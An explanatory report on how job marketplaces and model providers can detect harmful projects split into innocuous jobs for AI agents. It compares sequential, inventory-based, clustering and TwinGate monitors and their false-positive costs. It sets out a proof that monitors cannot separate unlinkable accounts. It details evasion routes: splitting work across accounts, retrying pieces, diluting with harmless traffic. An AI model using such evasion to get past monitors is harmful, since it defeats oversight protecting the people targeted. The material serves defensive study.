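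But those reviewers had a combined code change with a real flaw in it, while a single photograph job contains no flaw. If an owner told an agent to imagine how someone could misuse the results, it would probably think of surveillance at once, and just as quickly for the relief organisation. The exercise can therefore help the agent choose a question to ask, but it is a poor reason to refuse the job.

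### Accept, narrow, refer or decline

An agent should accept most jobs without fuss. It should accept a job that involves sensitive material if the client's answers are specific, fit the files and agree with whatever the platform has confirmed. It should then keep the answers with the job and stop if later files don't match them.

If the answers leave doubt, the agent may be able to do a safer part of the work. For example, it could remove blurred and duplicate photographs but not match faces until the relief organisation has confirmed the project. It has to tell the client that it is doing only part of the work. Anthropic asks this of Claude, and Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers it a good rule for people as well. On a marketplace, a client who paid for matched faces and got less without being told also has a fair complaint. Doing only the safer part may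 not help when a project has been split, because that part may be all the client wanted from this agent.

Referring a job to the owner makes sense when the decision depends on something the agent can't find out, such as whether the owner is willing to work for a government. The owner should set the conditions for referral in advance. OpenAI's 2025 rules describe an agreed scope for an agent's work, including the tools it may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop for approval. An owner could add a list of the kinds of material that always need a person's decision. The list has to be short, because an owner who gets fifty requests a day will start approving them without reading them. Owners also earn money from the jobs they approve, so their approval is weaker evidence that a job is harmless than a check by someone the job doesn't pay.

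The agent should decline the job when the client refuses to answer a reasonable question about sensitive work, when the answers contradict the files, or when the possible harm is so serious that a plausible explanation isn't enough. The refusal can be short and needn't accuse anyone, since the agent's suspicions will sometimes be wrong.

Declining a job protects the owner more than it protects the people in the photographs, because the client can offer the same job to another agent. That agent has no record of the refusal, and the client may give it a better-prepared answer. The platform should keep declined jobs on the client's record, along with the agent's question and the client's answer, even though no work was done or paid for.

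## Linking jobs from one client and across accounts

A platform that keeps declined jobs and clients' answers on file has the records it needs to catch a split project, but it still has to review the jobs together. Nobody can do that by hand on a marketplace where jobs sell for pennies, so researchers have built monitors to do it. Some reread a conversation each time it grows. Others keep an inventory for each client, or group similar requests from different accounts. Because nearly all clients are honest, the monitors' false alarms matter as much as the split projects they catch.

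### Rereading a conversation as it grows

The simplest stateful monitor works inside one conversation. When a new request arrives, the monitor reads it along with everything before it and estimates the probability that the requests together serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation. Otherwise the agent does the work, and the monitor checks again at the next request. In Zittrain's example, it would assess the fortieth comparison together with the previous 39, all against the same demonstrators.

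Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested this method in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, first released in June 2025. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, has about 4,600 tasks. They reported that a small, cheap language model with a carefully written prompt stopped 93% of the attacks and outperformed o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. The models under attack included GPT-4o, from 2024. These models are all several generations old, so the 93% figure is weak evidence about today's agents.

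The scoring was also generous. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that the study counted any flag as a catch if it was raised at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A monitor could therefore get credit for flagging the first message, before there was any evidence.

Pramod and colleagues reran the method on newer models. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm and had a language model, Gemma 4, play the agent and simulate its tools. In some versions they mixed harmless requests with the harmful ones. The table shows four of the 17 monitor configurations they compared, all running on Gemma 4 and set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. A flag counts as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful step began and no later than the step that completed the harmful goal.

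| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model has picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped, but the monitors timed their flags badly. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found one conversation with nothing harmful in it up to that point. An early flag does little damage if the platform only asks a question in response, but a platform that cancelled the job would have trouble explaining why.

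A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it judges. Pramod and colleagues ran a second set of tests in which the harmful instruction came from something the agent read, such as an email, rather than from the user. The monitor that judged what the tasks added up to was barely better than chance at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, while the monitor that judged the agent's actions separated them almost perfectly. A job platform has to guard against harmful instructions from both sources, so judging actions looks like the better default.

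Both whole-conversation monitors still worked well on the basic version of the split tasks when they ran on a small model with 2 billion parameters. But they reread the entire history at each step, so the total text they read grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

Pramod and colleagues also tested the monitors on versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these versions. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong, but a platform might not, since a refused request still belongs on the client's record.

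All of this assumes that the monitor can identify which requests belong together. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a monitor of this type on a mixed stream of requests from unconnected users, and it flagged more than 10% of the harmless ones. An owner who keeps hundreds of clients' jobs in one undivided log would probably have the same problem.

### Keeping an inventory for each client

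If a client starts a new conversation for every job, the account name still links the jobs. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) proposed storing each user's past requests and answers, and blocking the user once there is enough evidence. Deciding what to keep is hard because a busy client may have thousands of jobs, and a harmless-looking result may only start to matter when a later job supplies the part that goes with it.

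Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman built alongside their attack tests, stores a checklist for each client instead of the client's jobs. Specialists first list the components needed to cause each kind of harm. After each session, a language model reads what the agent produced and ticks any components it finds. The ticks stay on the client's record permanently. Magnet flags the client once the record holds a set fraction of the components for any one harm.

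Magnet analyzes only the agent's output, not the client's request, because a client can give any reason for asking but the output is what they receive.

Suppose that a known harm has five components, A to E, and that the threshold is four. One client's sessions might go like this:

| Session | Components in the agent's output | Client's inventory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | None | A |
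| 3 | A and C | A, C |
| 4 | B | A, B, C |
| 5 | E | A, B, C, E |

Magnet flags the client after the fifth session, although component D never appeared. No session produced more than two components, so a monitor that judged each session separately would have had much less evidence. The second A and the unrelated session did not affect the result. The flag also includes an explanation, that the client has four of the five components of a particular harm, which a human reviewer can use as a starting point.

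Isak and Dressman tested Magnet against two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 messages in a client's history that most resembled known attacks and judged them together. The researchers published percentages, which fit a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. The following counts assume that split.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | Harmless histories flagged, of 168 |
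|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 |

Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. Magnet caught 51 more attacks than the detector without memory, but only five more than the next-best detector, and chance could easily explain that difference.

The competing method may also have been at a disadvantage because it kept only 20 fragments of a client's history. The reference version in Ari Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), on which it is based, kept 50. In that paper's tests, the reference version was the only method whose recall held up both when harmless material diluted the attack and when the attack used milder wording.

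Isak and Dressman also tested 100 attacks with clutter added to their histories. At the heaviest level, the rival's recall fell from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. At one of the moderate levels, the rival did better than Magnet. A permanent checklist should not lose anything as the history grows, so Magnet's uneven results suggest that its language model didn't tick the same components each time it read the same kind of material.

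Magnet can find only projects whose components a specialist has already put on a checklist, and Isak and Dressman generated only two kinds of attack. Permanent ticks could also count against honest clients, because someone who orders varied work for ten years will collect more ticks than someone who orders it for a month. Letting old ticks expire would help these clients, but it would also help a harmful client who is willing to wait.

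The biggest assumption is that the client uses only one account. If the client in the example had ordered A and C from one account and B and E from another, each inventory would hold only two components, well short of four. Isak and Dressman suggest tying the inventory to something harder to multiply than a user name, such as a payment card, device or network address, but they haven't tested this.

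Model providers have the reverse problem with agents for hire. An owner's account mixes jobs from unrelated clients, so Magnet would eventually flag a busy, honest owner. The owner could prevent this by tagging each request with a code unique to the client. The provider could then keep one inventory per client without learning who the clients are.

### Counting volume, as banks do

An inventory would also miss the project in Zittrain's example. Every job there produces the same component, a judgement about whether two photographs show the same person, so the inventory would still contain only one component after a million jobs. Ignoring repetition protects Magnet against clutter, but in this project the repetition is the warning sign.

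Banks have a method for detecting this kind of splitting. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. It must also add up the cash transactions that it knows are by or for the same person on one business day, and report them if the total exceeds that limit. If a customer deposits $4,000 three times in a day, the bank must report the $12,000 total, although no single deposit required a report. Splitting transactions to avoid the report is itself a crime, called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally.

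A job platform could keep similar totals, but it would need a better measure of possible harm than the number of jobs, because a client can put one comparison in a job or a thousand. For photograph matching, it might count how many different people a client has tried to identify. A family album involves perhaps a few dozen people, a relief organisation might look for several thousand, and Zittrain's client would check the demonstrators against 72 million.

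Split projects are harder to detect than split bank transactions for three reasons. A bank can add up dollar amounts without judgement, but someone has to decide whether a face comparison and a request to sharpen a blurred photograph should be counted together. A platform also can't treat splitting as suspicious in itself, because honest clients use it to divide up their work. And a bank has usually checked its customer's identity, while a marketplace may know a client only by a wallet address.

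Under the banking rule, passing the limit leads to a report rather than a refusal, and many shops and restaurants pass it regularly without getting into trouble. This approach is well worth copying. A platform could treat a high total as a reason to look at the client's stated purpose again, and could set the limit fairly low because passing it wouldn't automatically block legitimate clients.

Adding up deposits works only within one bank, and only for people the bank can connect. If a customer recruits friends to make the deposits, the bank has to find out that they are all acting for that customer. A platform has the same problem when one client uses several accounts.

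### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

Brown and colleagues tried to do without the account name in the monitor they published in May 2026. They reasoned that the pieces of one attack tend to resemble each other because they all serve the same objective, even if they come from different accounts. Their monitor goes through four steps for each new request:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
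2. Another program converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar content close together. It adds the request to the nearest existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious members. If several of them have moderately high scores and the total passes a threshold, the group goes forward for review. A single request with a high enough score can also trigger a review.
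4. A second monitor, which is a language model, reads the suspicious members of the group together and decides whether to allow or refuse the new request.

Grouping makes it quick to check each new request, because the system compares it with a summary of each group. Comparing it with every earlier request would be far too slow on a large service. Only a small share of requests reach the second monitor, and about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

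Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated stream of ordinary agent work in which they hid computer attacks split across several accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate caught 55%. The new monitor also caught attacks up to 31% earlier.

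An extra 11 percentage points is a useful but modest gain. Both monitors ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a stronger model might improve either one. A "catch" means only that the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and by then the client may have received most of the other pieces.

Brown and colleagues report that the grouping monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. With only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81–87% of attacks at false-positive rates of 2.35–3.09%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.72%. The gap between the monitors is no larger in this test than in the busier one, but the false-positive rates differ, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. The figures do show that attacks are harder to catch in heavier traffic. A large marketplace would have far more than 100 honest conversations for each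 harmful one.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They found two weaknesses, and the researchers changed the design in response. The monitor also helped against ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers reused variants of the same text across accounts. Brown and colleagues still conclude that an attacker who works hard enough at hiding can complete part of a project.

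If every piece of a project gets a suspicion score near zero, the group never reaches the second monitor, however large it grows. Zittrain's jobs could easily score that low. They would probably all land in one group, but so would photograph comparisons for the relief organisation and for anyone sorting a family album. Grouping shows that requests are alike, which is much weaker than showing that they come from the same client.

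TwinGate, a system that Sun and colleagues published in April 2026, uses no account information. They trained a small text model on thousands of harmful projects that other models had split up. It learned to place the pieces of one project close together even when they were about different subjects, such as wiring and fertilizer. When a new request lands close enough to an earlier one, TwinGate blocks it. A second text model looks for near-copies of earlier requests and repeats the earlier decision, so that a harmless question isn't blocked just because many people ask it.

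TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful projects it had not seen in training, and it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one version of the test, the first block came on average between the second and third piece. The system handles more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, compared with about 200 for monitors built on larger language models. When the researchers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, at most 18% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 99% without the defence.

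These numbers are impressive, but the test was favourable in some respects. The same three models wrote the split projects for training and for most of the testing, although TwinGate lost only a little accuracy when the researchers kept one of the three out of training. The projects were also mostly sets of questions, which may have more of a common theme than a series of paid jobs. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a harsher test, in which honest users asked for the same components as the attackers. Under strict limits on false blocks, versions of all these monitors stopped almost nothing.

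### How many flags would be right

If harmful clients are rare, most flags will be wrong even with a false-positive rate of 1.47%. The screening rules for single jobs have the same problem.

Suppose a marketplace handles a million honest conversations and 100 harmful campaigns, and that Brown and colleagues' monitor performs as it did in their busier test:

- False flags: 1,000,000 × 1.47% = 14,700
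- Campaigns caught: 100 × 65.8% = about 66

There would be about 223 false flags for every campaign caught. If each caught campaign raised one flag, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. A campaign consists of several conversations, so it might raise more than one flag, but even with five flags per caught campaign, only about 2% of flags would be correct.

Even this is probably too optimistic. The example has 10,000 honest conversations for each campaign, a much higher ratio than the researchers tested, and they found that detection gets harder as honest traffic grows.

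The ordinary monitor would produce the same 14,700 false flags and catch 55 campaigns. On these figures, linking accounts is worthwhile because it catches 11 more campaigns without adding false flags. Raising the sensitivity is much less worthwhile. At a more sensitive setting, the grouping monitor caught 85% of attacks but wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations. Here that would mean 19 more catches and 28,300 more false flags, or roughly 1,500 false flags for each extra catch.

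The same sum can be done for the other monitors, using the results of their own tests.

| Monitor | Caught, per 100 harmful projects | False flags per million harmless cases | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the whole conversation, judging what the tasks add up to | 96 | Up to 100,000 | A conversation |
| Magnet | 75 | About 36,000 | A client's history |
| Brown and colleagues' monitor | 66 | 14,700 | A conversation |
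| TwinGate | More than 76 | Fewer than 2,000 | A single request |

This table doesn't show which method is best, because the tests used different attacks and the cases differ in size. TwinGate's rate applies to each request, so a conversation with ten requests could have up to a 2% chance of a false flag, which is no better than Brown and colleagues' result. Magnet's rate applies to a whole history, and a marketplace has far fewer clients than conversations. The rate for rereading conversations is the limit that Pramod and colleagues chose for their comparison. They reported recall at a fixed false-positive rate partly because a benchmark contains far more misuse than real traffic, which distorts any measure based on the share of flags that are right.

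How many false flags a platform can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. If a staff member spent five minutes on each of the 14,700 false flags, the reviews would take 1,225 hours, or more than seven months of one person's working time. With the invented costs from the earlier example, asking the client a question about each one would cost honest clients about $7,350 in total, while refusing the work would cost them $73,500.

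Requiring two flags before anyone acts would help less than it seems, because false flags probably don't fall on honest clients at random. A firm that tests its customers' computer security orders work every week that looks like an attack, and a monitor that wrongly flags the firm once is likely to do so again. The platform should record why a reviewer cleared a client, so that reviewers can use the same explanation to resolve the next flag of the same kind.

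A platform can also reduce the number of false flags per catch by narrowing the traffic it monitors closely. Suppose it applies the grouping monitor only to jobs that involve identifiable people, and that these make up 5% of honest conversations but include 80 of the 100 harmful campaigns. At the same error rates, the monitor would raise 735 false flags and catch about 53 campaigns, or 14 false flags for each catch instead of 223. The 5% and the 80 are made up, but the calculation shows why the tiers for client checks are useful here too. They select a group of jobs in which harm is less rare, which helps even though the monitor is no more accurate.

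### What a platform and a model provider can each record

All these methods need records, and neither a job platform nor a model provider has the full set. The table lists the kinds of evidence that could link jobs and who could collect each kind.

| Evidence | Job platform | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Several jobs from one client account | Yes | Only if the agent's owner passes on a code for each client |
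| One payment card, device or network address behind several client accounts | Yes, if it collects these details | No; it has the owner's details |
| Jobs that clients posted and withdrew, or that no agent accepted | Yes | Only those that an agent read using the provider's model |
| The client's stated purpose | Yes, if it asks | Only if the brief includes it |
| The same files in different jobs | Only if it can read the files | Yes, if the agents send them to the model |
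| The agent's individual steps | Rarely; it usually gets only the finished work | Most of them |
| Related jobs on other platforms | No | Yes, where the agents use the same provider's models |

The platform is better placed than a model provider to find out that two accounts belong to one client, because it can compare payment cards and devices and knows exactly when each job was posted. RentAHuman, for example, could easily have spotted the account that posted jobs in quick succession under three display names. A model provider would have had trouble noticing this, because agents might have started the jobs hours later, under different owners' accounts.

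Model providers are better placed to find out that two jobs use the same material. Suppose Zittrain's client spreads the work over ten accounts on three platforms, and always compares photographs with the same set of demonstrators. Each platform has only a few of the accounts, with no obvious connection between them, but the provider may receive the same faces repeatedly through agents with unrelated owners. It could detect exact copies by storing a hash of each photograph instead of the photograph itself. A cropped or resized copy would have a different hash, so finding those would require looser matching, which would produce more false matches.

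Repeated material is still only a clue that jobs come from the same client. After a storm, ten relief organisations might be working from the same public collection of missing-person photographs. The provider couldn't tell them from one client with ten accounts, but the platforms might be able to, because they could check who had posted the jobs.

Either side can use the other's records only if somebody matches a job on the platform to a session at the provider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a technique for tracing an agent to its owner that could help. The provider searches the sessions running at a particular time for a distinctive marker in the text that the agent has read. The short time window makes it practical to search every active session. A platform could put a random job number in each brief to serve as the marker. If it later suspected a client, it could give the provider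 that client's job numbers, and the provider could find the sessions in which agents had worked on those jobs. This would not work for agents that run on downloaded models, since no provider has their sessions.

An encrypted marketplace such as OKX's could still link accounts and count jobs, but it couldn't keep an inventory like Magnet's unless the agents reported what they had produced. The agents' owner could keep one instead, at least for the jobs their own agents had done.

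A platform can link jobs without keeping everything. Magnet needs only a list of ticks for each client, and a platform that counts volume needs only a few totals. In the TwinGate tests, Sun and colleagues merged similar old requests into single entries, and the system worked almost as well when its memory had room for only a quarter of the traffic. Its performance dropped noticeably at 15% and badly at 10%. Choosing how long to keep records is harder, because a platform that deletes them after 30 days can miss the link between jobs that a client posts a month apart.

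## What linking cannot detect, and what extra evidence would help

Keeping records for longer would help a platform catch more split projects, but a monitor with access only to requests and accounts will still miss some. The harm comes when one client combines the answers on its own computer, after the agents have finished. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun et al., August 2026) proves how much this limits any monitor.

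### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose ten accounts order photograph comparisons, all using the same public collection of pictures from a city after a storm. The accounts might belong to ten relief organisations that each keep their own results, or they might all belong to Zittrain's client, who merges the results to find protesters in the pictures. The jobs, account details and timing are identical in both cases.

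A monitor will also make the same decisions in both worlds, provided any random numbers it uses are the same. It has the same information when the first job arrives, so it makes the same decision. Its records are then still identical when the second job arrives, and so on up to the last job. If it lets every job through, the client completes the harmful project in one world and nobody does any harm in the other. If it blocks a job, it may have hindered that client or turned away a relief organisation, and no one can tell which from its records.

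A more sophisticated monitor could not tell the two worlds apart either. It could score the requests for suspicion, group them or read the agents' draft answers, but the requests are the same in both worlds, so its results would be the same too. Distinguishing the worlds requires information from another source, such as evidence of who paid for the jobs.

A model provider may be unable to link the jobs even when they all come from one marketplace account, because its customers are the agents' owners, not the client. The marketplace has this problem only when the client uses several accounts that the marketplace can't link.

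### How much honest work a monitor has to block

A monitor that can't identify the harmful client can still stop harmful projects by blocking some requests from everybody. Sun and colleagues worked out the best result any monitor could get this way. Their ideal monitor has unlimited computing power, the full history of requests, and exact information about which piece of which harmful project each request would supply. A real monitor would have less information because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can list every harmful aim in advance.

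To stop a project, the monitor must keep at least one necessary piece from the client. It can't tell the client's request for that piece from honest requests for the same thing, so it has to treat them all alike. The cheapest piece to block is the one that the fewest honest clients want. This leads to the following limit:

minimum attack success = max{0, 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β])}

- Attack success is the client's chance of getting every piece of a project, taking the project that the monitor stops least often.
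- β is the share of honest requests that the monitor blocks. It covers only requests for the same pieces, and it includes repeat attempts by honest clients.
- R is the number of times a client may try to get each piece.
- d measures honest demand. For each harmful project, take the piece that honest clients want least, and find what share of the honest requests for pieces it accounts for. The sum of these shares over all the projects is d.
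- The "max" means that the result can't fall below zero.

With one attempt, the formula reduces to 1 − β/d. Sun and colleagues use d = 0.0506 in one calculation. If the monitor may block 1% of honest requests, β/d is about 0.2, so about four fifths of the attacks succeed. The table gives the results for more attempts and the share of honest requests the monitor would have to block to stop every attack.

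| Attempts per piece | Attack success when β = 1% | β needed to stop every attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 21% |
| 16 | 99% | 46% |

Retries make the monitor block more honest requests because it has to block every attempt at the chosen piece, whoever makes it. Part of this increase comes from counting requests instead of clients, since an honest client who tries 16 times and fails counts as 16 blocked requests. If the platform instead counts the honest clients who never get what they asked for, R drops out of the formula. Turning away 1% of honest clients then leaves attack success at about 80%, which is still a poor result, however many attempts the platform allows. Counting clients is probably the better measure for a marketplace, since clients care mostly about whether the job gets done.

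Zittrain's project would be even harder to stop than the formula implies. Sun and colleagues treat a project as stopped if a single piece is missing, but a client who gets 95% of the face comparisons can still identify most of the protesters.

### The experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the limit on 91 programming tasks related to computer security. AI models refuse these tasks when asked outright, but will supply all the pieces separately. The researchers generated 11,393 honest requests for the tasks' 365 pieces, checked that the answers worked, and added ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks. They counted a monitor as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of the honest requests for the pieces and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

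They compared ten policies: no monitor, eight monitors that a service could actually run, and one policy that used perfect information about which piece each request would supply. The eight included adaptations of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' grouping monitor. They used 21 of the tasks for the main test and most of the others for training and tuning. The last row of the table is a comparison case outside the ten.

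| Policy in the main test | Attacks that succeeded | Matching honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Best usable monitor | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Perfect recognition of each piece, with all accounts pooled | 0% | 22.34% |
| Knowledge of who combined the answers | 0% | 0% |

A policy with perfect recognition stopped every attack, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the honest clients' matching requests. Even with blocks chosen in hindsight, stopping every attack would have meant blocking at least about 17% of those requests. When the same policy kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest requests, but every attack succeeded. Only knowing who combined the answers resolved this trade-off.

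This experiment is good evidence for the logic of the proof but weak evidence about real traffic. The researchers rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so that wording could not give the attacker away. Real attackers may be less careful. The experiment also doesn't show how well the individual monitors would perform at their best. Four of them ran on a small model with 2 billion parameters, and the version of TwinGate in the main comparison processed less than 5% of a typical request, although a repaired version still blocked nothing within the limits.

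The 22.34% may also overstate the problem in practice, because it applies only to honest requests for the same pieces. In one simulated stream, these requests made up 0.061% of honest traffic, and perfect recognition blocked about one honest request in 6,500 overall. Sun and colleagues warn that a rate measured over all honest traffic can make a monitor look less harmful than it is, since the blocks all fall on the same few customers. They are right, but a platform could ask those customers for evidence of their purpose instead of blocking them, which would be practical if so few were affected.

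### When the limit does not apply

The proof assumes that honest and harmful requests come from accounts that look equally unfamiliar, which isn't true when honest users are repeat customers. In one calculation where every honest request came from a new account, stopping all the attacks meant blocking 17.54% of matching honest requests. When the honest requests came from established, recognisable accounts, that share fell to about 0.80%, because the monitor could allow requests from those accounts and block requests from new ones.

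That advantage shrinks quickly if the attacker can retry. With established honest customers and a 1% limit on blocking, attacks succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. In a separate test that favoured them, two of the real monitors stopped 91% and 100% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt at each piece, but only about 1% when the attacker had two.

Rare pieces also help the monitor. If no honest client wants a piece the harmful project needs, the monitor can block it without turning away honest clients. In Zittrain's example, many honest clients want to compare faces, but hardly any have photographs of all 72 million citizens. A platform might therefore do better to look for unusual source material than to judge the comparisons.

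The biggest assumption is that the accounts cannbe linked. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies that copied Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Although the companies were well funded, Anthropic traced their campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

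*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies what a provider can do when such traces are missing. Khilar took real chat logs and added groups of accounts that were secretly working together to copy a model. A monitor could spot such a group only if the group stood out more than the most coordinated group of honest users that week. Honest users running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks. When the copying accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

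However, if the provider already knew 30% of the copying accounts from other evidence, those accounts' requests were enough to find nearly all the rest. This is the most encouraging result here, because it means outside evidence can be useful even when it is far from complete. But Khilar set the threshold with hindsight and assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for. The accounts also made similar requests, and the pieces of a split project may not resemble each other.

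### Why newcomers have to bear a cost

Unlinkable accounts are a problem mainly because they are easy to create. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted authority to verify identities, one party can practically always pose as several. Making each account solve a puzzle that takes computing power doesn't fully prevent this. A client with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants, and if the puzzles don't all come at once, the client can solve them one after another for any number of accounts. Asking existing accounts to vouch for new ones doesn't work either, because fake accounts can vouch for each other.

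Many services rely on phone numbers instead, but these are cheap too. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price of getting a fake account past a phone check at $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK. At the US price, a thousand checks cost $260, close to the price Motoyama and colleagues found years earlier for a thousand phone-verified Gmail accounts. In Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and photo ID rules apply, the average was $4.93. So regulation can raise the price a lot, but $5 is still not much for a client who needs only a few accounts.

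In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a community whose members meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can look up what a name has done before, but anyone can take a new name for free. If the community treats newcomers as well as established members, a cheat can drop a ruined name and return with a clean record. Cooperation survives if newcomers, including honest ones, accept worse treatment until they have a record of their own. A cheat who starts again then loses at least as much as they gained by cheating.

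Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better if people sometimes make mistakes or a few are malicious. With a large population and few mistakes, the community gets 1 − α/(2 − α) of the full benefit of cooperation, where α is the share of members replaced each period. It loses about 5% of that benefit if a tenth of members are replaced each period, and 11% if a fifth are. Marketplaces with many one-off clients probably lose more, though the proof only covers turnover below 30%.

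Honest newcomers bear most of this loss because they can't prove that they aren't past cheats using new names. If a marketplace instead gives anyone with a wallet the same terms as its oldest customers, it shifts the loss to the people whom harmful projects hurt.

### Identity and payment evidence

Sun and colleagues name several remedies that their proof doesn't cover, but they didn't test any of them. Verified identity is the most direct because it makes extra accounts harder to get, but it doesn't reveal where the answers go. If ten verified people pass their results to an eleventh, the platform still can't distinguish them from ten people working separately.

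Honest newcomers lose privacy when they identify themselves, but Friedman and Resnick describe a way to reduce that loss. A trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per community and uses encryption that prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Because members can't swap their names for new ones, they don't need to pay dues. *BioBind* (2026), a similar design, combines a biometric check for duplicates with logins that outsiders can't trace to a particular person. It would suit the human rights group that doesn't want a government to find its members' names, but someone still has to run the biometric check, and a person could still rent out a pseudonym.

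Payment trails are less intrusive, because clients have to pay anyway. If several accounts use one card, or one wallet funds them all, the platform can combine their jobs for review. The trail won't be complete, but Khilar's result suggests it may not need to be. Unrelated projects can also share a payer, so a match is enough reason to review the jobs together but not to ban anyone. Of all the remedies, this one probably gives platforms the most evidence with the least harm to honest newcomers.

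### Deposits and waiting periods

A platform could charge for each new account, but Friedman and Resnick found that a single fee rarely suits everyone. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats shuts out poorer honest people, and the best compromise may deter only some of the cheats while still shutting out some honest people. A deposit is easier on honest clients because they get their money back. Someone has to decide who forfeits the deposit, and on a marketplace the platform can do that.

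The platform can keep a deposit only if it can show that the client did something wrong, and it can't show that when the two cases look alike. A deposit therefore mainly ties up the client's money rather than punishing the client. How well it does that depends on how many accounts the project needs.

Deposits are a serious obstacle to projects that need huge volumes of work, but a trivial one to projects with a few valuable pieces. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new account must leave a $20 deposit and may order 200 comparisons before a review. Zittrain's client would need 360,000 accounts to compare one protester with 72 million citizens. The phone checks would cost about $94,000 at the US price, and the deposits would tie up $7.2 million, while Zittrain put the cost of the work itself at $17,000. A project that needs ten accounts would tie up only $200.

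That deposit is a thousand times the price of the work for an honest newcomer with a single two-cent job, and many would go elsewhere. The platform could require it only when the job involves identifiable people, as with the stricter identity checks.

The longer an account is used, the less its one-time creation cost also amounts to per period. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Identity Creation* with an account that costs K to create and is used for T periods, which works out to only K/T per period. They recommend charging every account in every period, and they designed a system that requires computing time instead of a payment. Each account must finish a new calculation before a common deadline, so somebody with thousands of active accounts needs hundreds or thousands of processors running at once. The calculations cost less than a cent per account per month, which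 is easy for newcomers to afford but doesn't deter a client with ten accounts.

Waiting periods have a similar weakness, because a client can wait out the period on a thousand accounts as easily as on one. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists an earlier scheme for the company's usage limits in which customers reached the top tier only after paying $1,000 and waiting at least 30 days from their first payment. Under the current rules, OpenAI raises an organisation's tier automatically as its total purchases grow. A wait gives a platform time to notice that accounts were opened together, and it spoils projects that can't be planned ahead, but it would also delay relief organisations in an emergency.

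### Reputation

A good reputation gives a client something to lose and helps the platform tell familiar clients from new ones. Sun and colleagues' figures of 17.54% and 0.80% show how useful that distinction could be. But reputation helps only if it is hard to fake, which it often isn't on agent marketplaces.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the ERC-8004 registries, where clients rate the agents they hire. Creating or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains studied. The researchers flagged 59–91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Without those reviewers' feedback, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid ratings.

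There are better designs. *Anduin* (2026) notes that hand-picked registries resist fakes but can't keep up as the number of services grows. *AgentValve* (2026) limits payments according to a network of trust between agents. Fake accounts can praise each other, but as a group they get only as much trust as honest agents extend to them. A platform could limit how much sensitive work a cluster of new clients may order in the same way. This would also burden newcomers, since those who know nobody would start with almost no allowance.

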